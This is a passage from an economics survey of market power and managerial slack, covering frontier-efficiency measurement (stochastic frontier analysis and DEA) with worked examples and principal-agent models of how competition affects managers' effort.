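Black (1999), in *Investigating the link between competition and discrimination*, found that women's share of managerial jobs also rose by about 4 percentage points. She found no significant drop in banking's share of employment, so weaker demand for bank workers probably doesn't explain the lower wages.

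These results fit Gary Becker's 1957 theory that an employer with a taste for discrimination gives up profit to employ the people he prefers, and can do so indefinitely only if competition is weak. The wage figures alone would also fit a simpler explanation, that men held the jobs with the most bargaining power and so received most of the rents. The promotions are harder to explain that way. They suggest that banks had been passing over capable women and stopped when it became too expensive.

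Black and Elizabeth Brainerd found a similar pattern in manufacturing between 1977 and 1994, using the part of the gender pay gap that education, age and race did not explain. In industries where the four largest firms had at least 40 percent of sales, a 10-percentage-point rise in the import share narrowed this gap by about 6.6 percent relative to competitive industries. Trade as a whole still lowered women's relative wages, so the loss of market power offset only part of that decline.

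In American trucking, most of the rent went to a union. Williams (2015), in *Firm-level determinants of wages and productivity*, describes Nancy Rose's study of the industry's deregulation in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when the wage advantage of union drivers shrank. Rose estimated that the Teamsters had captured 65 to 76 percent of the rents, which came to between 5 and 9 percent of the industry's revenue. Managers paid because the union could make them, so it would be odd to call this their choice.

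In John Van Reenen's study of 598 British manufacturers, which Williams also covers, wages rose in the years after a firm introduced a major innovation and later returned to their old level. Van Reenen had only each firm's average wage, so a change in the mix of workers could explain part of the rise.

### Slack that may pay for itself

Some spending that looks like slack protects the firm. Cyert and March thought that organizational slack steadies a firm because the firm can cut extras before essentials in a bad year. Suppose a factory pays 10 a year for a repair crew that is usually idle. If the crew prevents a loss of 150 one year in ten, it saves 15 a year on average. Someone comparing factories in a year without such a loss would count the crew as waste, though dismissing it would raise the factory's average annual cost.

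A competitive firm has the same reason to keep the crew, so this argument supports market power only if competitive firms cannot survive long enough to benefit. A firm that makes no profit in ordinary years may have to dismiss the crew after three quiet years, especially if its lenders can't tell a useful reserve from idleness.

The management scholars Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati made the related argument that slack lets people experiment. In a 1996 study of departments in two multinational companies, they found the most innovation at intermediate levels of slack. They reasoned that people with no spare time or money cannot try uncertain ideas, while people with plenty of both don't stop bad projects. But the causation may run the other way, since a department that innovates successfully may get a bigger budget as a result.

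Slack can also work as a fringe benefit and help a firm build a loyal workforce, according to Peter Bogetoft, whom Pradhan and Ray cite.

Even a manager's taste for sales can raise profit. Armstrong and Huck (2010), in *Behavioral Economics as Applied to Firms*, note that owners may gain by hiring an aggressive chief executive when rivals react to what the firm does. Suppose two firms share the market from the Hicks example, with unit costs of 80 and a price of 120 minus their combined output. If both maximize profit, each sells about 13.3 units and earns about 178. If one firm's manager likes sales enough to act as though units cost 70, and the other firm knows it, the other firm cuts back to 10 units. The aggressive firm sells 20 and earns 200, so its owners would lose profit by correcting her. If the other firm's owners hire a manager with the same taste for sales, each firm sells about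 16.7 units and earns about 111, but owners who corrected their own manager alone would earn 100.

### Why spare profit does not predict what a firm buys

Machlup thought managers' discretion depends mainly on their freedom from urgent worries about earnings, and much less on their independence from the owners. Managers have that freedom if no new firm is likely to enter the market and no existing rival is trying to expand quickly at the others' expense.

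He was much less confident about what they would do with it. His list of things that might please a manager includes leisure, a chauffeur, research, leadership in raising wages, and contributions to education and health. He suspected that much of the profit from restricted competition went to causes managers believed were worthy, and he saw no way to predict which ones.

Two firms with the same markup could each have 20 per unit to spare. One might spend the money on a larger head office, and the other on safety inspections that no customer asked for. Market power makes both kinds of spending possible, but managers choose between them according to their aims, within limits set by owners, unions and others who can bargain with them.

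## How slack is measured

The cost frontier is the lowest cost at which each level of output can be produced at given input prices. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they estimate it from the records of other firms and count a firm's distance from the estimate as inefficiency. Most studies use one of two methods. Stochastic frontier analysis fits a cost equation and allows for luck, while data envelopment analysis compares each firm with its best peers and, in its standard form, doesn't allow for luck.

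### Stochastic frontier analysis

Two groups of economists introduced stochastic frontier analysis in 1977. They started from an ordinary cost equation and split its error term in two:

ln C = ln C*(y, w) + v + u, with u ≥ 0.

C is the firm's actual cost, and C* is the frontier cost of output y at input prices w. Noise, such as a flood or a bookkeeping error, is v and can raise or lower cost, while u is inefficiency, which can only raise it. If a firm spends 95 on a unit it could make for 80, and v is zero, then u = ln(95/80) = 0.17. Its efficiency score is exp(−u), or 80/95 = 0.84.

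The researcher has to choose a formula for C*. In *The cost of market power in banking*, Maudos and Fernández de Guevara fitted the common translog form, a quadratic in logarithms, to 29,744 observations of European banks. They modeled operating cost as a function of loans, deposits, wages and the price of physical capital. They included population density and other national conditions so that a bank serving scattered villages would not look badly run. They left out interest costs because a bank that used market power to pay depositors little would otherwise have looked well managed.

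Each firm's residual from the fitted equation combines noise (v) and inefficiency (u). The distribution of residuals across firms makes it possible to separate the two on average. Noise is symmetric, raising costs as often as it lowers them, while inefficiency adds a long tail of high-cost firms. The more the residuals skew toward high costs, the higher the estimated inefficiency.

Researchers commonly assume that v follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σᵥ, and that u follows a half-normal one, the positive half of a normal distribution with standard deviation σᵤ. This gives three equations:

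- variance of the residuals = σᵥ² + 0.363σᵤ²
- third moment of the residuals (the average cubed deviation from their mean) = 0.218σᵤ³
- average inefficiency = 0.798σᵤ

Suppose the residuals have a variance of 0.0245 and a third moment of 0.00174. The second equation gives σᵤ = 0.2, and the first then gives σᵥ = 0.1. Average inefficiency is 0.16, which puts a typical firm's costs about 17 percent above the frontier. *Recent Advances in Causal Analysis of the Stochastic Frontier Model* (Centorrino and Parmeter, 2026) describes this moment-based calculation alongside maximum likelihood, which uses the full distribution of the residuals.

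The result depends heavily on the assumed shape of u. If u follows an exponential distribution instead, its third moment is 2σᵤ³ and its average is σᵤ. The estimate of average inefficiency from the same two numbers then falls from 0.16 to 0.10. Researchers may be able to tell which shape fits better from a large sample, but often not from a small one. Sometimes the residuals have their long tail on the low-cost side, and the half-normal estimate of inefficiency is then zero.

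### Estimating one firm's inefficiency

A regulator or an owner usually wants a figure for a particular firm. In 1982, James Jondrow and his coauthors showed how to calculate the average value of u among firms with a given residual ε. With half-normal inefficiency, it is

E[u | ε] = μ + s·φ(μ/s)/Φ(μ/s),

where μ = εσᵤ²/(σᵤ² + σᵥ²), s = σᵤσᵥ/√(σᵤ² + σᵥ²), and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. Here ε is measured from the estimated frontier.

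With σᵤ = 0.2 and σᵥ = 0.1, a firm 0.30 above the frontier gets a slack estimate of 0.24, because the formula attributes the remaining 0.06 to bad luck. A firm exactly on the frontier gets 0.07. Even a firm 0.10 below it gets 0.05, since it may have been both wasteful and lucky. The formula pulls every estimate toward the average, so the estimates vary less than the firms' actual slack.

Several years of data help because luck tends to even out over time. Some versions of the method use such data to separate persistent from temporary inefficiency. Persistent inefficiency is closer to what economists mean by slack, but a permanent handicap such as hilly terrain can look the same in the data.

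Acerenza and Rosas (2026), in *Stochastic Frontier meets Breakdown Frontier*, developed a way to check how much conclusions about efficiency depend on the assumed distributions of noise and inefficiency. Suppose the model gives a firm a score of 0.80 and a regulator wants to know whether the firm is at least 70 percent efficient. They calculate how far the true distributions could differ from the assumed ones before the data no longer support that conclusion. A larger error in one distribution leaves less room for error in the other. They note that such checks are largely absent from the field.

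### Data envelopment analysis

Data envelopment analysis (DEA) needs no cost formula and no assumed distribution of inefficiency. It goes back to a 1957 study by Michael Farrell, and Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Edwardo Rhodes gave it its modern form in 1978. For each firm, a computer looks for the smallest share θ of the firm's inputs with which a mix of its peers could match its output. If firm 0 uses inputs x₀ to make output y₀, the computer chooses θ and the weights λᵢ to

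minimize θ, subject to Σλᵢyᵢ ≥ y₀, Σλᵢxᵢ ≤ θx₀ and λᵢ ≥ 0.

The first condition requires the mix to produce at least as much as firm 0, and the second lets it use at most a share θ of firm 0's inputs. This version assumes constant returns to scale, so a firm could be scaled up or down without changing its output per unit of input. Adding the condition Σλᵢ = 1 allows for variable returns, because the mix must then be a weighted average of real firms.

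Suppose firm A uses 10 staff to make 10 units, B uses 20 to make 30, and C uses 30 to make 30. B makes 1.5 units per worker and the others make 1. Under constant returns, a firm a third of B's size could match A's output with 6.67 staff, so A's efficiency score is 0.67. C also scores 0.67, because B makes the same output with 20 staff instead of 30.

Under variable returns, A scores 1 because it is the smallest firm, so no average of the three uses fewer staff. C still scores 0.67. Whether A is wasteful therefore depends on whether a firm that small could work as productively as B, which we can't tell from these data.

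Firm D uses 20 staff to make 20 units. Under variable returns, an average of A and B makes 20 units with 15 staff, so D scores 0.75. But perhaps nobody can run a firm halfway between A and B. The "free disposal hull" method compares firms only with real firms, and none of them makes 20 units with fewer than 20 staff, so D scores 1.

| Firm | Staff | Output | Constant returns | Variable returns | Real peers only |
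|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| D | 20 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1 |

Simar and Wilson (2026), in *Nonparametric Models of Production*, survey tests that can help researchers choose between these assumptions. They stress that researchers should check both constant returns and the use of averages against data.

DEA also becomes less informative as researchers add inputs and outputs. Suppose A has 10 machines, B has 20 and C has 15. C now scores 1 even under constant returns, because no mix of the others makes 30 units with so few machines. With enough inputs, nearly every firm is best at something. Cooper and Tone (1995), in *A Survey of Some Recent Developments in Data Envelopment Analysis*, explain that DEA in effect gives each firm the weights on inputs and outputs that produce its highest score.

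Simar and Wilson give a formula for the loss of precision. With 1,000 firms and five inputs and outputs in total, DEA under variable returns is about as precise as a correctly specified statistical model with 100 firms. With twelve inputs and outputs, it is about as precise as that model with 8 firms. *A Unified Maximum-Margin Framework for Data Envelopment Analysis* (Akahoshi, Ueda and Kitahara, 2026) proposes a scoring rule that separates firms more sharply in such cases. The rule leaves each firm out of the group that sets its standard but keeps its score between 0 and 1. This sharper ranking adds no information about the frontier, so it can't replace a larger sample.

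### Leibenstein and Maital's use of DEA

Leibenstein and Maital (1992), in *Empirical estimation and partitioning of X-inefficiency*, proposed data envelopment analysis (DEA) as a way to measure an organization's X-inefficiency and divide it into parts. DEA suits Leibenstein's theory because it doesn't assume that firms minimize cost.

Firm D's efficiency score is 0.67 under constant returns and 0.75 under variable returns. The 0.75 measures how efficient the firm is for its size, and the ratio of the two scores, 0.67/0.75 = 0.89, reflects the loss from being the wrong size. A manager could be responsible for the first shortfall but have no control over the second.

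Herimalala and Gaussens (2012), in *X-Efficiency of Innovation Processes*, applied a variant of DEA to 80 innovative small and medium-sized businesses in Normandy. They separated technical inefficiency from congestion, in which more of an input reduces output. They found X-inefficiency in 71 percent of the firms and traced it mainly to difficulties in coordinating the search for new ideas with the use of existing ones, although the DEA score alone can't establish that cause.

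### Typical scores and how far the methods agree

The largest set of estimates is for banks, which report similar data and produce similar things. Frantz describes a 1997 review in which Allen Berger and David Humphrey found an average efficiency score of 0.77 across 130 studies of financial institutions in 21 countries. For US banks, the average was 0.84 in studies that assumed a formula for the frontier (as in stochastic frontier analysis) and 0.72 in studies that did not (as in DEA). If these scores measure cost efficiency, they imply costs 19 percent and 39 percent above the frontier, respectively.

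Individual studies vary much more. Frantz lists averages for Chinese financial firms from below 0.5 to 0.97. In two of the studies, the same pair of economists put banks below 0.5 in 2007 and at 0.87 in 2009.

Different samples explain some of this, but the methods also give different results on the same data, as they did for 32 Greek public hospitals. One reason is that standard DEA counts a lucky year's output in full when it sets the benchmark, while stochastic frontier analysis would treat part of it as noise. Suppose B made its 30 units in an unusually good year and normally makes 24 with its 20 staff. A's score under constant returns should then be 0.83 instead of 0.67, so B's luck accounts for half of A's apparent waste.

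DEA can also make firms look too efficient. If the data contain no noise, the best firm in the sample is usually somewhat worse than the best possible firm, and never better. Simply resampling the data doesn't measure this error, because no resample contains a firm better than the best one observed. Simar and Wilson describe modified resampling methods that give valid margins of error.

Stochastic frontier analysis can allow for luck, but if its formula for the frontier is wrong, it may count the resulting error as inefficiency. Simar and Wilson report that researchers seldom test the translog formula, and that it often fails when they do. *Stochastic non-smooth envelopment of data* sets out a hybrid method that fits a frontier without assuming a formula, then separates noise from inefficiency in the residuals. That separation still requires assumptions.

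An industry average from either method is therefore rough, and a single firm's score is rougher still. A result is more convincing if both methods rank the same firms lowest.

### Waste that peers share

Both methods compare firms with other existing firms, which is a serious problem for studying market power. In Leibenstein's model of an industry that settles into shared waste, every firm spends 90 on a unit it could make for 80. DEA gives them all a score of 1. Stochastic frontier analysis finds no long tail of high-cost firms and estimates the frontier at 90. A national monopoly has no domestic peers. To detect this kind of waste, researchers need an outside standard, such as foreign firms, engineering estimates or the same firms' costs after a rival arrives. Interviewers can also score a firm's management practices directly.

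Measuring output by revenue creates another problem. A monopoly that spends 95 per unit and charges 100 has a revenue-to-cost ratio of 1.05, while a competitive firm that spends 80 and charges 80 has a ratio of 1. A researcher using this measure would rank the wasteful monopoly as more efficient.

### Linking the scores to market power

Many researchers first estimate efficiency scores and then check whether firms with more market power have lower ones. The first step usually assumes that inefficiency is unrelated to anything else in the cost equation, but the second looks for such a relation. *An Internally Consistent Approach to the Estimation of Market Power* (Tsionas, Malikov and Kumbhakar, 2018) estimates efficiency and its relation to market power together for US banks, which reverses the sign of the relation.

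Even when a policy change is clear, its effect on slack can be hard to separate from its effect on what an efficient firm could produce. Centorrino and Parmeter illustrate this with Finnish dairy farms that switched to organic production. Organic rules change how much even the best farm can produce, and a farmer who is still learning may fall further short of that. Farmers who choose to switch may also have been more or less efficient to begin with. Comparing the change in output on these farms with the change on others gives the total effect, but doesn't show how much comes from the rules and how much from farmers falling further short. Centorrino and Parmeter recommend estimating both in a single model. The same problem arises when researchers compare firms' costs before and after a rival enters.

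### Output that nobody records

Stigler's objection to X-inefficiency also applies to these scores. Sickles and Zelenyuk, in *Measurement of Productivity and Efficiency*, describe a version of it in which a firm's product includes "non-traded" output, such as its employees' health and leisure. Button and Weyman-Jones (1994), in *X-Efficiency and Technical Efficiency*, set this kind of argument aside because nobody could prove it false. That is reasonable when the unmeasured output could be anything, but researchers can test the claim when a critic names a specific output.

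Two firms each make 1,000 units a year. Firm P has 20 staff. Firm Q also has 20, plus 5 reviewers who look for mistakes that could cause a rare accident. If the data contain only staff and units, DEA gives P a score of 1 and Q a score of 0.80. Stochastic frontier analysis would also tend to count the reviewers as inefficiency, since they raise Q's cost every year.

Suppose each employee costs 100,000 a year, an accident costs 50 million, and Q's reviewers lower the yearly probability of an accident from 3 percent to 1 percent. P spends 2 million a year on staff and has expected accident losses of 1.5 million, for a total of 3.5 million. Q spends 2.5 million on staff and has expected losses of 0.5 million, for a total of 3 million. Q therefore has the lower total cost, although it looks wasteful when only staff costs are counted.

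As with the idle repair crew, this may not show up in accounting records for a long time, because P has about a 74 percent chance of going ten years without an accident.

Listing the reviewers as a separate input doesn't solve the problem. Q's θ rises to 1, because Q has no more ordinary staff than P, but DEA still reports five surplus reviewers. Confusingly, specialists call such a surplus "slack" too. Cooper and Tone describe a measure that averages these surpluses and any shortfalls over all inputs and outputs. It gives Q a score of 0.67.

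Adding safety as an output raises Q's score but overcorrects. Under variable returns, Q scores 1 because no peer is as safe, and it would still score 1 with 500 reviewers as long as it remained the safest firm. To judge whether the reviewers are worth their cost, a researcher needs to know how many accidents they prevent and how much each accident would cost.

Accident records can supply the first number only if the sample is very large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between yearly accident risks of 3 percent and 1 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, a researcher would need about 770 years of records from firms with reviewers and another 770 from firms without. Following 77 firms of each kind for ten years would provide that many. The firms would also have to be similar in other respects, since a firm may hire reviewers because its work is unusually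 dangerous.

Records of the mistakes reviewers stop provide evidence much sooner. If Q's reviewers stop 40 serious mistakes a year, and one such mistake in 2,000 would have led to an accident, they lower the yearly risk of an accident by 2 percentage points. The firm can find out how many mistakes they miss by inserting known errors into the work they review. The one-in-2,000 rate is harder to establish because it requires evidence on what happened when similar mistakes got through, including how often a later safeguard caught them.

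How much an accident would cost Q also depends on how much of the damage others pay for. If Q would pay only 10 million of the 50 million, and customers and neighbors the rest, the reviewers save Q an average of 200,000 a year and cost it 500,000. Q's owners would see the reviewers as an avoidable cost, even though they save Q, its customers and its neighbors a total of 1 million a year.

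## Formal models of competition and managerial effort

Economists have found it surprisingly hard to prove that competition makes managers work harder. A rival reduces what a firm can afford to waste, but a monopoly's owners want waste removed too, as Alchian and Kessel pointed out, and they can pay managers to remove it. A rival also takes customers, and a firm with fewer customers gains less from a lower unit cost. If its owners then become less willing to pay for effort, competition could increase slack.

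Most of the formal work uses principal-agent models, in which a firm's owners (the principal) hire a manager (the agent) and see the firm's results but not her effort. They can't tell whether high costs come from bad luck or low effort, so they tie her pay to results, and she works only as hard as that pay makes worthwhile.

### Farrell on rivals as a source of information

Farrell (2001) argued in *Monopoly Slack and Competitive Rigor*, written in 1983, that slack must be a problem of information. In his example, a manager chooses between two production techniques, each cheap with probability p. She can pick one at random, or take the trouble to inspect one and use it if it is cheap and the other if it is not. If p is 1/2, a random choice gives low costs half the time and inspection gives them three-quarters of the time.

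Low costs are weak evidence that she inspected anything, so the owners have to reward them heavily. Inspection raises the chance of low costs by p(1 − p). If s is the trouble of inspecting and her utility is the logarithm of her pay, she inspects only if

p(1 − p) × ln(R₁/R₂) ≥ s,

where R₁ is her pay when costs are low and R₂ her pay when they are high. With p and s both equal to 1/2, R₁ must be at least 7.4 times R₂. She dislikes such a gamble, and the owners have to compensate her for it. If she could earn 1 elsewhere, the cheapest contract pays her 2.72 or 0.37, and about 2.1 on average. Owners who could watch her inspect would pay only 1.65.

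Now suppose a second firm chooses between the same two techniques. A manager who inspects always finds the cheap technique if there is one, so she never has high costs while her rival has low ones. The owners can pay her a flat 1.65 and threaten a severe penalty for that outcome. A manager who inspects never suffers the penalty, so the owners don't have to compensate her for risk.

In this example, the monopoly's owners profit from inspection only if low costs are worth at least 4.5 more to them than high costs. If they can compare their firm with a rival, the threshold is 2.6. Suppose low costs are worth 4 more than high costs to a monopoly and 3 more to each of two competitors. The monopoly's manager then chooses at random, while the competitors' managers inspect. But if competition reduces the value of low costs to 2, no manager inspects.

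The saving is much larger when cheap techniques are rare. With p at 0.1 and s at 1, the monopoly would have to pay its manager over 4,000 times what she could earn elsewhere, compared with 2.72 times for a firm with a rival.

The comparison works only if the managers don't collude. If they agreed to use the same technique without inspecting it, their costs would always match and neither would risk the penalty. The firms must also face similar choices, but they don't have to serve the same customers. A railway monopoly could compare its chief executive with the head of a foreign railway. Farrell's model is therefore an argument for having a comparable firm, which need not be a competitor.

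### Hart's shared costs and Scharfstein's reversal

Hart (1983), in *The Market Mechanism as an Incentive Scheme*, showed that competition can reduce slack even if owners never compare managers. In his model, all firms' costs rise and fall together, as they might with the price of fuel. Owners run some firms themselves and maximize profit, while hired managers run the others. A manager sees the year's input costs before she decides how hard to work, but the firm's owners see only the profit.

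Hart assumed that managers have unusual preferences. A manager will do anything to avoid falling below a certain minimum income but places no value on money above it. She therefore works just hard enough to earn the minimum, and reduces her effort when good luck makes that easier.

Suppose a firm's owners require a profit of 20 per unit and the price is 100. In an ordinary year, the unit cost is 80 if the firm is well run, so the manager has to run it well to meet the requirement. In a good year, she could get the cost down to 70, but she can let it rise to 80 and still deliver 20, so she wastes 10 per unit.

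When the manager's firm has many owner-run rivals, a good year lowers their costs too. They expand and push the price down to, say, 93, so she can waste only 3 instead of 10. If half of all years are good, average slack falls from 5 to 1.5. If only her own firm's costs fell, the rivals would have no reason to expand, and she could still waste 10.

The owners could do even better by making the manager's contract depend on the price. They could infer from a price of 93 that the year is good, and so demand a profit of 23. Hart assumed that they cannot do this, because he wanted to isolate the effect that competition has through profits.

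In *Product-Market Competition and Managerial Slack*, Scharfstein (1988) gave managers more ordinary preferences, under which extra money always has some value to them. If managers respond strongly enough to money, Hart's result reverses and competition increases slack.

The numbers above can illustrate how such a reversal might happen, although the example is much simpler than Scharfstein's model. Suppose the manager would remove the slack in a good year for a bonus of 4. Without rivals, removing it is worth 10 to the owners, so they pay the bonus and the slack disappears. With rivals, removing it is worth only 3, so they don't pay, and the slack of 3 remains. Hart's manager would have ignored the bonus in both cases.

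Few executives are indifferent to money above a minimum, so Hart's version looks like the special case. Scharfstein concluded that economists did not yet understand how competition affects incentives, because the answer depended so heavily on what managers want. He did not conclude that competition usually makes managers lazier.

### Hermalin on executives' income

Hermalin (1991), in *The Effects of Competition on Executive Behavior*, looked for general conditions under which competition reduces slack. He split competition's influence on an executive into four effects and found that each could increase or reduce slack.

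One way competition can affect an executive's effort is through her income. Suppose she could earn 1 million a year by working flat out, but always gives up a fifth of what she could earn for an easier life, so she takes 200,000 worth of ease. If competition reduces what she could earn to 600,000, she takes only 120,000 worth. Economists call ease a normal good if people take less of it when they become poorer.

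Hermalin's conditions for competition to reduce slack include that ease is a normal good and that competition lowers the executive's expected income. The second condition may not hold, because Dam and Robinson-Cortés (2020), in *Executive compensation and competitive pressure in the product market*, summarize studies of deregulated industries in which firms raised executives' pay when competition increased.

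In Hermalin's model, stronger shareholders can also reduce slack and make it more sensitive to competition, so strong shareholders and competition can reinforce each other. The British evidence from Nickell, Nicolitsas and Dryden suggested instead that a strong shareholder can substitute for competition.

### Schmidt on the threat of closure

Schmidt (1997), in *Managerial Incentives and Product Market Competition*, added the possibility that the firm closes. Competition makes closure more likely if costs stay high, and a manager who would lose her job works harder to prevent it. But competition also reduces the firm's profits, which can make lower costs less valuable to the owners and give them less reason to pay the manager a bonus for achieving them.

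A simplified example based on Schmidt's model shows how these two effects combine. A manager chooses effort p, which is also the probability that she lowers the firm's costs. Her disutility from effort is p²/2. If costs stay high, she expects to lose T, the probability of closure times her loss if the firm closes. If costs fall, the owners gain G and pay her a bonus b. They can't fine her, and her salary is high enough to keep her in the job.

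Raising p a little brings her closer to the bonus and further from losing T, so she chooses

p = b + T.

The owners expect to gain p(G − b), which equals (b + T)(G − b). They maximize this by setting the bonus b at (G − T)/2, which makes the manager's effort (G + T)/2. If T exceeds G, they pay no bonus and her effort is T.

In the table, unit cost is 95 if the manager fails and 80 if she succeeds. The last column gives the effort of an owner who runs the firm herself, gains G from lower costs and has no job to lose.

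| Market | G | T | Bonus | Manager's effort | Average unit cost | Owner's own effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 90.50 | 0.60 |
| Some rivals | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 89.00 | 0.50 |
| Many rivals | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | 89.75 | 0.20 |

When the first rivals arrive, the manager's fear of losing her job (T) grows by more than the owners' gain (G) shrinks, so effort rises from 0.30 to 0.40. When more arrive, G falls by 0.3 and T rises by only 0.05, so the owners stop paying a bonus and effort falls to 0.35. Schmidt found the same pattern in an example where effort can rise as competitors enter a monopoly but eventually falls when competition becomes too intense. He also identified circumstances in which competition always reduces slack.

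Effort falls at the end, and unit cost rises, because cost reductions have become less valuable to the people who would have to pay for them, not because the manager has become lazier. In the crowded market, she works harder than an owner would, because she is protecting her job as well as the firm's profit.

The bonus also shrinks as effort rises from 0.30 to 0.40, because fear now provides part of the incentive that money provided before. A researcher who saw only the pay contracts might conclude that the owners had become more tolerant of slack.

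### Raith on entry and exit

In Schmidt's model, competition weakens incentives by reducing profits. Raith (2003), in *Competition, Risk, and Managerial Incentives*, pointed out that low profits also drive firms out of the market. The survivors then sell more, so they gain more from any reduction in unit cost.

In his model, customers and firms are located around a circle. Each customer compares firms by price plus travel cost. The travel cost t represents how much products differ, so a low t means close substitutes. With M customers and n firms of equal cost, each firm charges t/n above its unit cost and sells M/n units. New firms enter until each firm's profit, Mt/n², equals the fixed cost F of operating. The number of firms is therefore √(Mt/F), and each sells √(MF/t) units.

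Suppose M is 1,000, t is 10 and F is 100. The table shows the effect of changing each one separately. The last column shows how much the firm would save at its existing sales if its unit cost were 0.10 lower.

| Change | Firms | Price minus unit cost | Units per firm | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1.00 | 100 | 10 |
| Closer substitutes (t falls to 2.5) | 5 | 0.50 | 200 | 20 |
| Larger market (M rises to 4,000) | 20 | 0.50 | 200 | 20 |
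| Cheaper entry (F falls to 25) | 20 | 0.50 | 50 | 5 |

All three changes halve the margin, so a researcher who measured competition by margins would see three equal increases in competition. But the saving from lower costs doubles in two of the cases and halves in the third. Counting firms doesn't help either, because a larger market and cheaper entry both produce 20 firms.

Raith proved the corresponding result for managers' pay. In the model, owners offer stronger incentives to cut costs when products become closer substitutes or the market grows. They offer weaker incentives when entry becomes cheaper, even though governments often try to increase competition by lowering entry costs.

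The effect of closer substitutes depends on exit. If all ten firms stayed after t fell to 2.5, each would still sell 100 units, and a small cost saving would be worth no more than before. Raith's model therefore describes an industry after firms have had time to enter and leave. It fits restaurants or trucking better than a dominant firm protected by high barriers to entry.

Cuñat and Guadalupe (2005), in *How Does Product Market Competition Shape Incentive Contracts?*, describe a more general model by Xavier Vives. Competition makes customers more responsive to a firm's costs, which strengthens the incentive to cut them, but it also leaves each firm with a smaller market. Vives found that the net effect is ambiguous in general, but the first effect usually dominates. Cuñat and Guadalupe's own evidence is consistent with this, since the British firms most exposed to foreign competition tied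 directors' pay more closely to performance when competition increased.

### Newer models

Farrell treated a rival as a source of information, but rivals can also make a manager's effort harder to judge. *Competition, Managerial Slack, and Corporate Governance* (Golan, Parlour and Rajan, 2015) models this case. A monopoly's owners have reason to suspect the manager when profit falls, whereas a competitive firm's profit may fall simply because a rival has found a cheaper method. Owners must then pay more to induce effort, and slack can increase.

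Comparing a firm with its rival is still useful if the same events, such as a rise in fuel prices, affect both. If their results differ mostly because of the rival's own luck, the rival's success adds noise to the comparison. Owners may be able to filter out some of this noise by observing the rival's costs directly, which is easier for gravel than for software.

The form of the manager's contract also affects effort. Metcalf and Simpson (2009), in *Competition, Contracts, and Innovation*, assumed that owners can pay a manager only a fixed share of total profit. Suppose an improvement costs her 1 in effort and would raise a monopoly's profit from 190 to 200. She would need at least a tenth of the profit to make the improvement, so the owners would have to pay her 20 to raise profit by 10, and they forgo it.

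In a competitive market, the same improvement might raise profit from 32 to only 40. The manager now needs an eighth of the profit, or 5, which is less than the 8 that the improvement adds. The owners therefore pay for it, although it is worth less to them than it was to the monopoly's owners. Metcalf and Simpson found that, with this kind of contract, competition often increases innovation even where it lowers the direct gain from innovating. The monopoly's owners could avoid the problem by paying a bonus of 1 for the improvement itself, if they could specify it in advance and check that it had happened.

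Owners may also set a manager's incentives to influence rivals. In Dam and Robinson-Cortés's model, established firms decide how much to produce before new firms enter, and the entrants can see the managers' contracts. Stronger incentives make low costs more likely, so the entrants expect high output from the established firms and produce less themselves. The more entrants the established firms expect, the stronger the incentives they give their managers.

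If firms compete by setting prices, this result reverses. An established firm that cuts its costs aggressively provokes price cuts from its rivals, so its owners prefer to give managers weaker incentives. Aggarwal and Samwick (1996), in *Executive Compensation, Strategic Competition, and Relative Performance Evaluation*, likewise argued that owners limit incentives to avoid price wars, and predicted weaker incentives in more competitive industries. In both models, a firm can have high costs because its owners want to avoid provoking rivals to cut prices.

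*Designing Managerial Incentives in Competitive Markets* (Ivars, 2026) offers the most useful of the newer models for sorting out these disagreements. It distinguishes between the information owners get from a rival's results and the value of effort in the market. Two firms each hire a manager, who can work or shirk and then succeeds or fails. Suppose working costs her 1 and raises her chance of success from 0.3 to 0.6. If the owners judge her only on her own result, they must pay her 3.33 for success, or 2 on average, to get her to work.

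Suppose that the rival's manager also works, and that the two firms tend to succeed or fail together. Success while the rival fails is then stronger evidence of effort, so the owners pay a bonus only for that outcome. If it happens 18 percent of the time, instead of the 24 percent expected if the firms' results were independent, the bonus must be 8.33 but costs only 1.5 on average.

In Ivars's model, if effort is worth 1.8 to the owners, they will pay for it only if they can compare their manager's results with the rival's. If competition lowers its value to 1.4, they won't pay for it, however informative the rival's results are. Information determines the form of the contract, and the market determines whether owners offer one. Ivars interprets Hicks's quiet life as a case in which effort isn't worth paying for.

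### Which kind of competition

The newer models add ways for competition to raise or lower slack, but none restores a general rule. They make it clearer that economists have used "more competition" to mean different changes, which lead to different predictions.

| Change in the market | Predicted effect on effort or incentives | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A comparable firm appears | Stronger, because owners can compare | Farrell |
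| Rivals' luck affects the firm's profit | Weaker, because effort is harder to judge | Golan and colleagues |
| More owner-run firms share the same cost changes | Stronger if managers want only a minimum income; can be weaker if they respond to money | Hart; Scharfstein |
| Executives' expected income falls | Stronger under some conditions, if ease is a normal good | Hermalin |
| More rivals raise the risk of closure and reduce profits | Can rise at first and fall later | Schmidt |
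| Closer substitutes or a larger market, with free entry | Stronger | Raith |
| Cheaper entry | Weaker | Raith |

A new rival's effect on a dominant firm's effort depends largely on whether the rival could put the firm out of business. A firm that earns 20 on every unit can lose many customers before closure becomes a serious risk. In the simplified model, a first rival might lower G from 0.6 to 0.5 and leave T at zero, so effort would fall from 0.30 to 0.25 and the firm would become slightly more wasteful. If the rival's products were close substitutes, lower costs might instead win back customers, and G could rise.

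Competition may raise managerial effort only slightly, or even reduce it, until a rival is strong enough to threaten the firm's survival or the manager's job. Her job can be at risk long before the firm is, if the owners would replace her for losing market share.

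## Tests of the quiet-life hypothesis in banks and under antitakeover laws

Theory does not settle whether market power makes firms wasteful, so economists have turned to data. Many have studied banks, which sell similar products in many separate markets. Others have studied American companies whose managers gained protection from takeovers when state laws changed. The best-known early studies of both banks and takeover laws supported Hicks's quiet-life hypothesis, but later work has cast doubt on much of that evidence.

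### Costs in concentrated banking markets

Berger and Hannan (1998), in *The Efficiency Cost Of Market Power In The Banking Industry*, tested whether US banks are less efficient in more concentrated local markets. In a 1994 version of the study, they used a sample of banks that held over two-thirds of the country's bank assets. They related each bank's cost efficiency to concentration in its local market, controlling for region, state regulation, size and corporate governance.

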